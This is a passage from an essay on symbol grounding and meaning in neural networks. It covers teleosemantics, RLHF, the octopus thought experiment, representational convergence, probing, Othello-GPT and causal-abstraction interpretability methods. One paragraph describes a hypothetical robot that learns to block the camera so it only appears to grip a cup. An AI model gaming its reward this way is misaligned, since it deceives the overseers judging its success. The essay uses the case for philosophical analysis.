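Müller himself points to a way out when he says that plants have goals but no semantics. If so, giving an agent a goal does not give it a meaning, and one could ban ready-made meanings but allow ready-made goals. The zero semantic commitment condition would then be weaker than it was meant to be, since it would allow both the frog's detector and some trained networks. It would still exclude a programmer typing in a rule for what counts as a cup, which is the kind of help that first made people suspicious of robots like Shakey.

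### Goals from designers and training

This solution works for machines only if goals that people choose can give a machine meanings of its own. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a 2026 post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, doubts that they can. Engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that keep a motor at a steady speed, until the internal states produce the right behaviour. In both cases, he says, a human judges success.

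The objection seems right about the greenhouse alarm. The owner sets the standard for its success, and she can change that standard at will. If she decides to use the alarm as a draught detector, its response to a gust of wind becomes a success instead of an error, although nothing in the alarm has changed.

A trained state is different, because its history doesn't change when its owner changes their mind. Suppose engineers rewarded a robot for lifting cups, and one of its internal states survived training because it carried information about where the cups were. The engineers chose the goal, but their choice is now a past cause of the state, just as a shortage of food is a past cause of the frog's detector. The engineers can also be wrong about what they produced. They may label a state CUP when training selected it for tracking saucepan handles as well. They could not make this mistake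 if the state's meaning were only their interpretation.

Prem (1995), in *Dynamic Symbol Grounding, State Construction and the Problem of Teleology*, ran a small experiment on how much a trainer's goal matters. He showed networks a repeating series of tiny images, one of which appeared twice in each round. A network that sorted the images by similarity, taking account of what came before, could learn a label for each item in the series. Prem then trained a second network to report only whether the repeated image was appearing for the first or second time, and tried to attach the same labels to its internal states. With a small number of categories, this failed, and he could attach only labels that matched the network's task. The goal had changed what the states carried information about, not just how people described them. This doesn't show that the states referred to anything, since attaching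 a label requires only a good correlation.

Cojocariu raises a different worry, about language models. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that feed and flee, whereas a language model's connection to the world comes from the people who rate its answers. A frog that misses flies starves, while a network that gives bad answers merely has its weights adjusted. But the theory requires only that some states persist because of the information they carry, and a further argument would be needed to show that the system must also be harmed by its errors.

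The part about raters is more serious, because selection acts on what earns the reward, which may differ from what the designer had in mind. If someone rewards the robot while watching it on a video screen, training will keep whatever states lead to movements that look right on the screen. Those states will also track cups as long as cups that look lifted really have been lifted. But if the robot learns to hold its gripper between the camera and the cup, so that it only appears to have a grip, the state behind the movement is still doing what training selected it for. On a teleosemantic view, the designer's wish for that state to be about cups does not affect what it represents.

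## Grounding in models trained on text

Unlike a robot rewarded for lifting cups, a language model trained only on text encounters no cups, or even pictures of them, in training. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that such a model cannot learn what its words mean.

### The octopus

Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never come across most of what the castaways discuss, but it is very good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering both castaways itself.

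Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. The octopus in their thought experiment has only the signals, and they think nobody could work out the intentions from those alone. They also conclude that the octopus's use of language would eventually go wrong. For example, it would have no appropriate reply if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult.

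As a prediction about language models, this has turned out to be false, although the models have an advantage over the octopus because they are trained on far more than two people's messages. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models often give plausible answers to such questions, and therefore change the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The changed version is a better test of Bender and Koller's main claim, because the question becomes whether even perfect replies could lack meaning of their own.

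Many people feel that the octopus's "coconut" means nothing to it. That intuition relies on what the octopus is aware of, just as Searle's argument relies on what the man in the room is aware of, so it doesn't settle whether some state inside the octopus is about coconuts.

### The sensorigraph

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to test whether the octopus lacks only the right senses. They imagine a *sensorigraph*, a recording of what people see, hear and do in their daily lives. A network called the S-model learns to predict the next clip of the recording from the clips before it, just as a language model predicts the next piece of text. It would link the word "football" to the look of a ball, the sound of a kick and the movement of a leg, so its sensorimotor grounding would be nearly ideal. But the S-model has never kicked anything itself and, like a language model, only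 continues records that people have produced.

The example shows that a system can have rich sensorimotor links without having interacted with the things its words are supposed to refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a sensorigraph would contain far more information about the world than text does, and that captioned photographs would fall somewhere in between, but they regard these as differences of degree. Someone who sides with Bender and Koller can accept this too and still conclude that neither network's states refer to anything, so the case for reference in language models needs a separate argument.

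### Training on human feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing and training selected the state for carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models easily meet the first condition. People write about a world they perceive and act in, so the patterns in their writing depend partly on that world. Even word order can reflect it, as when "veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened. A model's link to coconuts, for example, runs through the people who wrote about them. Many human concepts also depend on other people, and most of us can talk about enriched uranium without having been near any. But someone who reads about uranium has handled other metals, whereas all of a text-only model's links to the world run through other people. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and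 Millière call this complete dependence a substantial difference from the biological case.

Selection is harder to establish. Training a model to predict text seems to give its states only the function of tracking text. But developers usually train chatbots further, often with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*:

1. Developers collect prompts, including factual questions that have one correct answer.
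2. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
3. People rank the answers by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness.
4. A second network learns to predict these rankings.
5. The developers adjust the model so that its answers score higher with the second network.

Suppose one of the questions is what the capital of Australia is. The raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital. States that carry this information help the model score well, so training preserves them. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, such states acquire the function of tracking facts about Australia. If the model later answers "Sydney", it misrepresents Australia as well as continuing the text poorly. The states can have this function even if the model is usually wrong, just as the rabbit's alarm can be about foxes even though wind usually sets it off.

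One objection is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If they all thought Sydney was the capital, training would favour "Sydney". So perhaps the states have the function of tracking the raters' opinions. Those opinions and the facts coincide in most of the training, as flies and small dark things do for the frog, so it is hard to say which the states were selected to track. But even if they track opinions, the states are about something outside the text. The objection is also weaker when a computer checks the answers, for instance by running a program the model has written.

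Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text can be enough for grounding in some narrow domains. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network with limited capacity may predict better if it keeps track of the situation than if it memorises wordings. If a story says that Anna handed John the cup, keeping track of who has the cup will help the network predict the next sentence, however the handover was phrased. The best evidence comes from networks trained on the moves of board games, where fixed rules determine what can happen next.

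On their account, CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, is a poor candidate for reference despite the pictures it has processed, because its training did not reward getting facts about the world right. This is odd, because a network that matches photographs of dogs with captions about dogs presumably does better if it tracks dogs. If this kind of reasoning supports reference in a network that predicts game moves, it should also support reference in CLIP.

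### Meaning as conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) doubt that meaning depends on reference. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) describes Piantadosi and Hill's view as a form of *conceptual role semantics*, the theory that a state's meaning comes from its relations to the system's other internal states. For example, someone who knows that a cup holds liquid, usually has a handle and often stands on a saucer has grasped part of the role of "cup". Language models capture many such relations.

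This view works well for "and", and it explains how "unicorn" can have a meaning although there are no unicorns. It works less well for "cup", because relations among words alone, as in Harnad's dictionary, do not connect any word to cups. Floridi and colleagues add that in humans the roles depend on perception, action and social practice, so the same pattern of relations in a model need not have the same meaning.

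A defender can reply that meaning involves more than reference. That seems right, since someone who could pick out every cup in a shop but didn't know that people drink from them would lack much of the concept. Conceptual role then explains this part of meaning, but Harnad's question was about reference.

### Colours and directions

If the relations among words mirror relations among things, a model could learn about the structure of the world from text. To test this, researchers compare distances inside a model with distances in the domain that the words describe. Here is an example with invented numbers:

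| Pair | Distance between the words' vectors | Distance between the colours |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 2 | 30 |
| orange, green | 5 | 70 |
| red, green | 6 | 110 |

The units differ, but the order is the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared language models' vectors for colour terms with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances reflect how different two colours look to people. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the study found that the two structures corresponded. Liétard and colleagues (2021) predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' vectors better than chance, and larger models gave better predictions.

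Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could use such structure after seeing a few examples. They drew grids out of text characters and placed one special character in each to illustrate a term such as "left" or "northeast". The prompt gave the correct terms for some grids and asked for the term for a new one. The largest model, GPT-3, could name positions in new grids, including some whose terms were missing from the examples, but smaller models could not. GPT-3 could still do the task when the researchers rotated the whole grid world, so that the usual directions no longer applied.

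In their colour test, the prompt paired names such as "red" with codes such as 255, 0, 0, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light. GPT-3 did well at producing codes for related colours that were not in the examples. This is weaker evidence, because many web pages list colour names beside their codes, and the answers may have been in the model's training text. That text is much less likely to have placed north on the right, so the rotated grids are the better test of whether the model had learned how directions relate to one another.

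### Convergence between models

Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that this kind of match is part of a wider trend. Their *Platonic representation hypothesis* is that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the ones that work for many, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

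They also give an idealised mathematical argument, which uses *pointwise mutual information*, a measure of how much more often two events *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

If 10% of kitchen scenes contain a cup and 5% contain a saucer, 0.5% would contain both by chance. If 4% actually contain both, that is 8 times as many, and the PMI is the base-2 logarithm of 8, which is 3. If every type of event always produced the same word and the same picture, and no two types shared either, "cup" and "saucer" would occur together in texts exactly as often as their pictures do in albums, so the PMI would be the same. Some common training methods train a network to arrange its vectors so that the dot product of two vectors is roughly the PMI of the things they represent. With unlimited data and capacity, a text network and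 an image network would therefore arrive at the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. Real texts and pictures don't match events one to one, since one word covers many different cups and a photograph doesn't show what is inside the cupboard.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that separately trained systems share structure. In one study, Schnaus and colleagues matched ten categories in a vision model with the same ten in a language model, without any examples of correct pairs. They checked all 3,628,800 possible pairings for the one that best preserved the distances between categories, which in the best case matched all ten correctly. A faster version sorted a standard set of photographs into ten categories with 51.1% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. Other results in the review are much weaker. When researchers compared language models'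 vectors with the brain activity of people listening to stories, the better model's average correlation was about 0.09.

Ramidi and Scharp argue that such convergence could solve the symbol grounding problem. They quote the philosopher Anders Søgaard's observation that someone describing a hike will probably use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" close together because people encounter those things together. The same experiences shape photographs and sound recordings, so they show patterns similar to those in text. Ramidi and Scharp propose that a model's words are grounded if they co-occur in the right patterns and those patterns were caused in the right way.

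They reject Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, which they interpret as the claim that the shared structure represents reality at its most fundamental. Dragons do not exist, but the English word "dragon" has a vector near those for "serpent" and "monster", its Portuguese equivalent has a vector near those for "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons follow the same pattern.

They also discuss whether the shared structure could come from the methods rather than the world. Computers can compress a spreadsheet and a photograph into the same file format even though their contents are not similar. Many networks likewise rescale their vectors and compare them by similar rules, which might make unrelated data look alike. This would be a serious problem for the proposed solution, which requires that the world, as people experience it, caused the patterns.

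### Why matching structure is not enough

One structure can fit several domains. Suppose a model has four vectors arranged in a square, each next to two others and opposite the fourth. North, east, south and west are related in the same way. Any of the four vectors could stand for north, and either of its neighbours could then stand for east, which gives eight equally good matches. The four seasons are also related in this way, with spring opposite autumn and summer opposite winter, so there are eight more. The square alone doesn't determine whether it represents directions or seasons, or which corner is north. Similarly, in Patel and Pavlick's rotated grids, the model could attach what it had learned about directions to the grid in more than one way, and the examples in the prompt determined which.

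A larger structure has fewer good matches. Ramidi and Scharp cite Roads and Love, who found that the correct match between words and images becomes easier to identify as the number of concepts grows. With thousands of words, there may be only one good match among the domains anyone would think of trying.

But even a unique match would not be enough for reference, because matching works in both directions. If the vectors for colour words match the colours, then the colours also match the vectors, yet red is not about a list of numbers. Two language models can also match each other closely without either being about the other. Jha and colleagues converted one model's text vectors into another's format without any paired examples. The results had a similarity of up to 0.92 with the vectors the second model produced for the same texts, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

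Ramidi and Scharp avoid some of these problems by requiring the right kind of cause. But Fodor also described symbols as connected to the world "in the right way", and most of the difficulty lies in explaining what that way is. Ramidi and Scharp's reply to the octopus argument leaves this open too. They imagine giving the octopus a camera, so that it can compute vectors for its pictures and look for a transformation that aligns them with the vectors for the castaways' words. It might then be able to produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one. This could work, but they say the octopus must already know what one of the two sets of vectors refers to. Alignment could then extend reference from pictures to words, but we would still need to explain what makes the pictures' vectors about anything.

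### A link between scenes and words

These studies compare finished models with an outside domain. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead followed how a link between a scene and a word developed during training. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that included notes on what was happening, for example that a child took a book from her mother. They gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for its use in scene descriptions and one for its use in speech. The network therefore started with no closer link between *book* in a scene description and "book" in speech than between *book* and "milk", and had to learn any connection from the transcripts.

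After training networks from scratch to predict the next word, the team tested them on 100 common nouns. In one test, the scene says that a child asked for a new *book*, and the child then says "I love this". Wu and colleagues measured how strongly the network expected "book" to come next, and then replaced the *book* in the scene with something else, such as a *toy*. They measured expectation by *surprisal*, −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the network gives to the word. The *grounding information gain* is

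average surprisal with the wrong scene − surprisal with the right scene.

For instance, if the network gives "book" a probability of 0.2 after the book scene and 0.02 after the toy scene, the difference in log probability is log 10, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms. The team averaged this difference over ten contexts for each noun and 99 wrong nouns for each context.

These tests used Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and the gain grew steadily during training. Memorising which scene words and spoken words often appear close together cannot fully explain the gain. Early in training, the gain followed how often the two forms of a word had appeared in the same stretch of text, but this relationship later weakened while the gain kept growing.

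Transformers pass information from one position in the text to another through *attention heads*. In a twelve-layer network, the flow from the scene word to the prediction of the spoken word was strongest in layers 7 to 9. Wu and colleagues found *gather heads*, mostly in layers 3 and 4, that bring information from earlier words to the position of the scene word, and *aggregate heads*, mostly in layers 7 and 8, that carry information from there to the point where the network predicts the spoken word. In one example, a child painted a picture of a *horse* and then said "my favorite animal is the". A single aggregate head in layer 7 linked the scene word *horse* to the prediction "horse".

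To check that the heads mattered, the team switched them off and compared the result with switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads:

| After 20,000 training steps | Surprisal with these heads off | With random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 4.76 |
| Gather heads | 4.69 | 4.79 |

With all heads on, the surprisal was 4.77. Only turning off the aggregate heads made the right word harder to predict. Each test had about seven of these heads on average, so the link depends largely on a small part of the network.

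The team repeated the experiment with photographs in place of scene notes. They processed the photographs with a vision network trained without text, and created wrong scenes by painting over the object with an image generator. The effect was smaller but followed the same pattern. Late in training, switching off about 34 aggregate heads raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96. Switching off random heads raised it to 8.11, so about a third of the increase may come from losing that many heads, regardless of their kind.

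LSTMs, an older type of network, barely learned the link. A one-directional LSTM reads a text once from beginning to end, updating a running summary after each word. By the time the child says "I love this", the network can use the scene's *book* only if the summary has preserved it, whereas a Transformer can go back to the word itself. Wu and colleagues think that LSTMs fail because they compress what they have read and cannot look up a particular item by its content. Compression alone cannot explain the failure, because Mamba-2, a newer type of network, also keeps a running summary and did learn the link. It did so even in a four-layer version that, like the LSTMs, had no shortcut connections between layers. The network seems to need a way to retrieve a specific item from its summary.

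Wu and colleagues call their finding grounding, but they acknowledge that the transcript experiments can also be seen as a study of *symbol binding*, or how symbols become connected to one another. The scene notes are also words, typed by someone who knew what a book was, so in Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms the network learned a relational link. The version with photographs is closer to Harnad's proposal, in which a network learns to name its sensory input. In both versions, the attention heads explain how information about the scene reaches the spoken word, but not what makes the network's state a state about books.

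### Whether models bypass the problem

Floridi and colleagues think language models get around the grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using texts that people have already grounded. People connect words to the world by perceiving things, handling them and holding one another accountable for what they say. A person who wants to know about snow can read about it or go outside and look. A language model turns a prompt into an output, which a human reader then interprets as a claim about snow. The model never has access to snow. It learns that people *say* that Paris is the capital of France, which is different from learning that it is.

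Floridi and colleagues define when a model's answer to a question is sound. Let *H* be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and *A* the set of claims that a reader draws from the model's answer. The answer is sound if every claim in *A* is also in *H* (*A* ⊆ *H*). If someone asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound although it leaves out water. Adding "soil" makes the answer unsound, and they count that addition as a hallucination. They think such errors are inevitable, because a model without grounding cannot distinguish a plausible sentence from a true one.

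This test measures whether a model's answers agree with a set of texts, not whether its states refer to anything. In one example, a customer service chatbot from the payments company Klarna correctly answers a question about programming. This counts as a failure because the company's documents don't cover programming. Errors are also weak evidence that a model's words are ungrounded, since people whose words are well grounded often say false things.

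The argument about borrowing is stronger. Floridi and colleagues grant Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that states inside a model may track features of the world, but object that they do so only through what people have written, and that "inheritance is not possession." The best reply is that borrowed reference can still be reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state came to have a meaning from whether it has one now. Someone who learned about uranium from a book owes the word's meaning to other people, but still talks about uranium. Floridi and colleagues can answer that this reader also has plenty of experience of her own. That difference is real, but they would still have to explain why a speaker can borrow most of her words and refer with them, while a model that borrows all of its words refers to nothing.

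Floridi and colleagues extend the argument to systems with cameras and robot bodies, which they say process only representations of the world. But when a person looks at a cup, the brain also receives only nerve signals from the eye. They reply that human perception involves experience, which machines lack. This reply makes grounding depend on consciousness, so learning from text is no longer what disqualifies a model.

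Their argument is also weaker when feedback doesn't depend on what people believe. Suppose every book gives the wrong boiling point for some liquid, and developers reward a model when its answers match thermometer readings from the boiling liquid. Floridi and colleagues would count the readings as more human-made content. But the model could learn the correct boiling point even though nobody had written it down or believed it.

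## Testing conceptual descriptions of neural networks

A network rewarded for matching thermometer readings may develop a state that tracks temperature, but its numbers are unlabelled. Researchers who suspect that certain activations encode the temperature can test this by trying to predict the temperature from those activations, or by changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output.

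### Probes

A *probe* is a program that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations. To test whether the cup robot's activations contain information about cups, they might record the activations for 10,000 photographs, half of them showing a cup, then train the probe on 8,000 and test it on the rest. A *linear* probe computes *w·x + b*, the same kind of sum that recovered the position of a robot's hand, and predicts "cup" when the result is above zero. A non-linear probe is usually a small neural network.

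If the probe classifies 95% of the new photographs correctly, the activations carry information about cups. But the network may not use that information, and a network trained only to distinguish day from night probably would not.

Researchers can also credit a network with a concept that a powerful probe has learned itself. A large enough probe could learn to find cups from raw pixels alone, although the pixels contain no concepts. A network with random weights scrambles the pixels but can preserve much of the information in them, so a probe may succeed there too.

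In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that probes, and even some methods that change activations, yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for chance hits. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. For a probe, one alternative is that it would do just as well on an untrained network.

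### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the colour of the discs already on the board.

Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the same type as a language model to continue lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network has 25 million weights and more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. Probes could read the board position from the network's activations, and non-linear probes did this better than linear ones.

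Li and colleagues then edited the activations to correspond to a different board, for instance one with a single disc's colour flipped. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The network had received the same moves as before, so the edited activations must have caused the change. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, though Li and colleagues claim such control only "in certain situations".

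A year later, Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe was enough if it was trained to detect a different concept. They report that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" and it is Black's turn, or if it is "yours" and it is White's turn. No weighted sum of "mine" and "Black's turn" gives the right answer in all four cases, which explains why linear probes for black and white did poorly. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's moves by adding vectors to its activations. When a probe fails, the network may lack the information, or the researchers may have probed for their own concept instead of the one the network uses.

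In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the test to seven language models. All of them learned the layout of the board, and their internal features were very similar, which fits the idea that separately trained networks converge.

A probe tests whether a state carries information about the board, and editing the state tests whether the network uses that information. These are two of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for reference. Neither method tests a third condition, that training selected the state for carrying that information, but training that rewards legal moves would plausibly do so.

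### Causal abstraction

Editing one square tests one fact, but Geiger and colleagues developed a test for a whole algorithm, beginning with *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They write the algorithm as a *causal model*, a set of variables with rules that determine each variable's value from the values of others. An intervention sets one variable directly and leaves the rules for the others unchanged. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if researchers can pair its variables with parts of the network so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. This definition adds interventions to the commuting diagram used in theories of implementation.

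Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One description of how it does this is that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. Researchers think that a certain group of activations holds *S*. They can test this with an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations in the group. If the description is right, they encode *S* = 9.
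3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite the group with the recorded activations.
4. Let the network finish. The description predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

Nobody wants the answer 12 to either problem, so a network that had merely memorised the right answers would have no reason to produce it. Other descriptions make other predictions:

| What the group really holds | Output after inserting values from (4, 5, 6) | Output after inserting values from (4, 5, 9) |
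|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| The final total | 15 | 18 |

The first swap cannot tell *a* + *b* from *b* + *c*, because every number in the second problem is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first. The second swap can. Researchers therefore run many swaps and calculate the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

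number of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output ÷ number of swaps

If the network gives the predicted output in 930 of 1,000 swaps, the score is 0.93. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), also by Geiger and colleagues, uses this score to measure how closely a description fits when it does not hold exactly. A network can solve a task perfectly and still score badly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) works through such a case and concludes that the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under the pairing the researchers tried, though a different pairing might work.

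A pairing can be bad because no single neuron holds the variable. Suppose two neurons in the adding network have the activations *x* = 2*S* + *c* and *y* = *S* − 2*c*, and the rest of the network computes the answer from these. On (1, 2, 3), *x* is 9 and *y* is −3. On (4, 5, 6), *x* is 24 and *y* is still −3. Swapping *x* alone makes the network output 15, and swapping *y* alone leaves the output at 6, so neither neuron passes the test. But *S* always equals (2*x* + *y*)/5, and *c* always equals (*x* − 2*y*)/5. If researchers translate the activations into *S* and *c*, replace only *S* with 9 and translate back, they get *x* = 21 and *y* = 3, and the network outputs 12.

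In a real network, nobody knows the right translation in advance. Geiger and colleagues therefore use *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a linear map until swaps made through it have the predicted effects as often as possible. They then measure how often the predictions hold for swaps that the search did not use.

### Replacing vectors with an equation

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ask whether a network's vectors contain combinations of symbols. If a network represented a sentence by adding up its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation, because the order of addition makes no difference. To distinguish them, the network needs some way to mark which animal does the chasing.

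Paul Smolensky, one of the study's authors, proposed a solution in 1990. In a *tensor product representation*, each *filler*, such as "cats", has a vector, and so does each *role*, such as subject. To combine them, multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers. Then add up the grids for all the pairs. Suppose "cats" is (2, 5), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the sums are:

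| Sentence | First column of the grid | Second column of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 2, 5 | 3, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 1 | 2, 5 |

The study's general formula is *W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*, where *f* is a filler, *r* is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. *W* stretches and rotates the sum, and *b* shifts it. After this step, no single number has to represent the subject, but a network can still use the pattern.

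McCoy and colleagues call the procedure DISCOVER. They first choose which fillers and roles to look for. They then adjust the vectors in the formula, along with *W* and *b*, until its results are as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and count how often the network still gives the entire correct answer.

They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters, testing ten copies of each of four types of network on each task. With roles that give a letter's position counted from both ends of the list, average accuracy was above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of network type and task, and 0.973 in the other. The fit depended on the choice of roles. Roles that counted only from the left worked poorly for networks that reversed lists. Roles based on a letter's neighbours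 also did worse than positions counted from both ends, even though there were 729 of them rather than 21, so the formula had many more numbers to adjust.

McCoy and colleagues then studied the vectors that seven language models produce for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence. They trained separate networks to reconstruct the words from these vectors, so this experiment did not show that the language models themselves used the structure. A further experiment tested whether the language model GPT-OSS-20b did. Its tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. This time the team replaced the vectors for the whole problem in every layer, except for wording that was the same each time, and let GPT-OSS produce the answer. With the best roles, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.36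 percentage points, in arithmetic.

These roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object". The formula also had to include earlier words in the vector for each later word. Versions in which each vector encoded only its own word did worse.

If the formula is right, researchers can subtract one filler-role pair from the vectors and add another. McCoy and colleagues edited the vectors for the problem −2 + 3 × −4, whose answer is −14, to replace 3 with 8. GPT-OSS should then answer −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They also changed the role of "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and GPT-OSS responded as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Changing a word's identity usually required editing little more than the vectors for that word, but changing its role worked much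 less well unless they also edited the vectors for other words.

The formula might just store a separate vector for each pair, such as "cats as subject". To check, the team left some pairs out when fitting the formula and then tested it on examples that contained them. If three pairs in an example are new and the network has no systematic way of combining fillers and roles, the formula can only match fillers to roles by chance, and it will be right one time in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. It did clearly better than chance for almost all the networks, with exceptions that included GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

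These results weaken Harnad's claim that the patterns in neural networks do not break down into parts that recombine, because in these tasks they largely do. McCoy and colleagues call the networks approximately symbolic, since the edits fail about one time in ten. In the test with full stops, the reading network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences correctly from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors and 96% from the formula's imitations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the formula is a clean version of a structure that GPT-OSS realises with some noise. That is plausible, because the reading network had been trained only on the real vectors. But the formula is given the correct words and positions for each sentence, so it can also supply details that the real vectors have lost.

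The study does not explain how GPT-OSS builds these vectors. The researchers chose the roles and, for each task, wrote programs to assign a role to every word. The results also have no bearing on what the words refer to, because GPT-OSS can treat "polite" as an adjective describing the economists whether or not anything inside it is about politeness.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

The tests so far depend on limits to how researchers may translate between activations and concepts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such limits, interchange interventions can confirm any algorithm for a task in any network that meets five conditions:

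1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions allow a false description to pass the test. Suppose a network adds three numbers without ever computing *a* + *b*. Its activations for (4, 5, 6) still identify the input, so a map can simply list them under *S* = 9. When someone inserts this *S* into the run on (1, 2, 3), the map translates the combination of *S* = 9 and the third input, 3, into whatever activations will make the rest of the network output 12. The swap succeeds because the map has done the addition. The labels for Putnam's rock also depended on a map that did the computation.

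Sutter and colleagues also trained maps, because a proof that such a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. Their non-linear maps were neural networks that can also run in reverse. In one task, a small network received four items and had to decide whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, the algorithm that first compares the items in each pair scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the network no longer held the two comparisons separately by then. With non-linear maps, it scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

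Another task used language models from the Pythia family. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. But non-linear maps could also align the algorithm with smaller models that had failed to learn the task, and these maps scored 100% on models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

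With linear maps, by contrast, the score rose roughly in step with the largest model's ability to do the task during training, and came close to perfect only at the end. A useful test should produce this pattern, so the failure of the non-linear maps is a reason to restrict the maps rather than give up on interventions.

A particular restriction is hard to justify. A test that pairs variables only with separate neurons would miss *S* in the two-neuron example. A linear map would find it, but would miss anything that the network encodes non-linearly. Researchers have found non-linear encodings in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody had yet found one that plays a causal role in a language model trained on ordinary text. This makes linear maps a reasonable first choice for these models, but does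 not prove that they are enough.

Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it. Some proposed reporting a probe's complexity along with its accuracy, or measuring how well it can memorise arbitrary answers and correcting for this. Others preferred probes that allow the shortest description of the data. All of these approaches would also make sense for maps. Testing on new examples helps too, since a codebook that lists particular inputs has no entry for a new one. But the maps that succeeded on random networks succeeded on swaps kept out of their training, so the new examples need to differ from the old ones in relevant ways. Leaving whole combinations of fillers and roles out of training, as McCoy and colleagues did, gives a harder test.

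Their formula is also much less open to this objection than a non-linear map. It builds its vectors from the words and their roles, using one kind of multiplication and a sum, and cannot look up which activations would produce a desired answer. For −2 + 3 × −4, it supplies the numbers and their positions, and GPT-OSS still has to calculate −14. The role labels give the formula some help, though, because they already specify which noun an adjective describes, and working that out is part of understanding a sentence.

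### Partial and complete accounts

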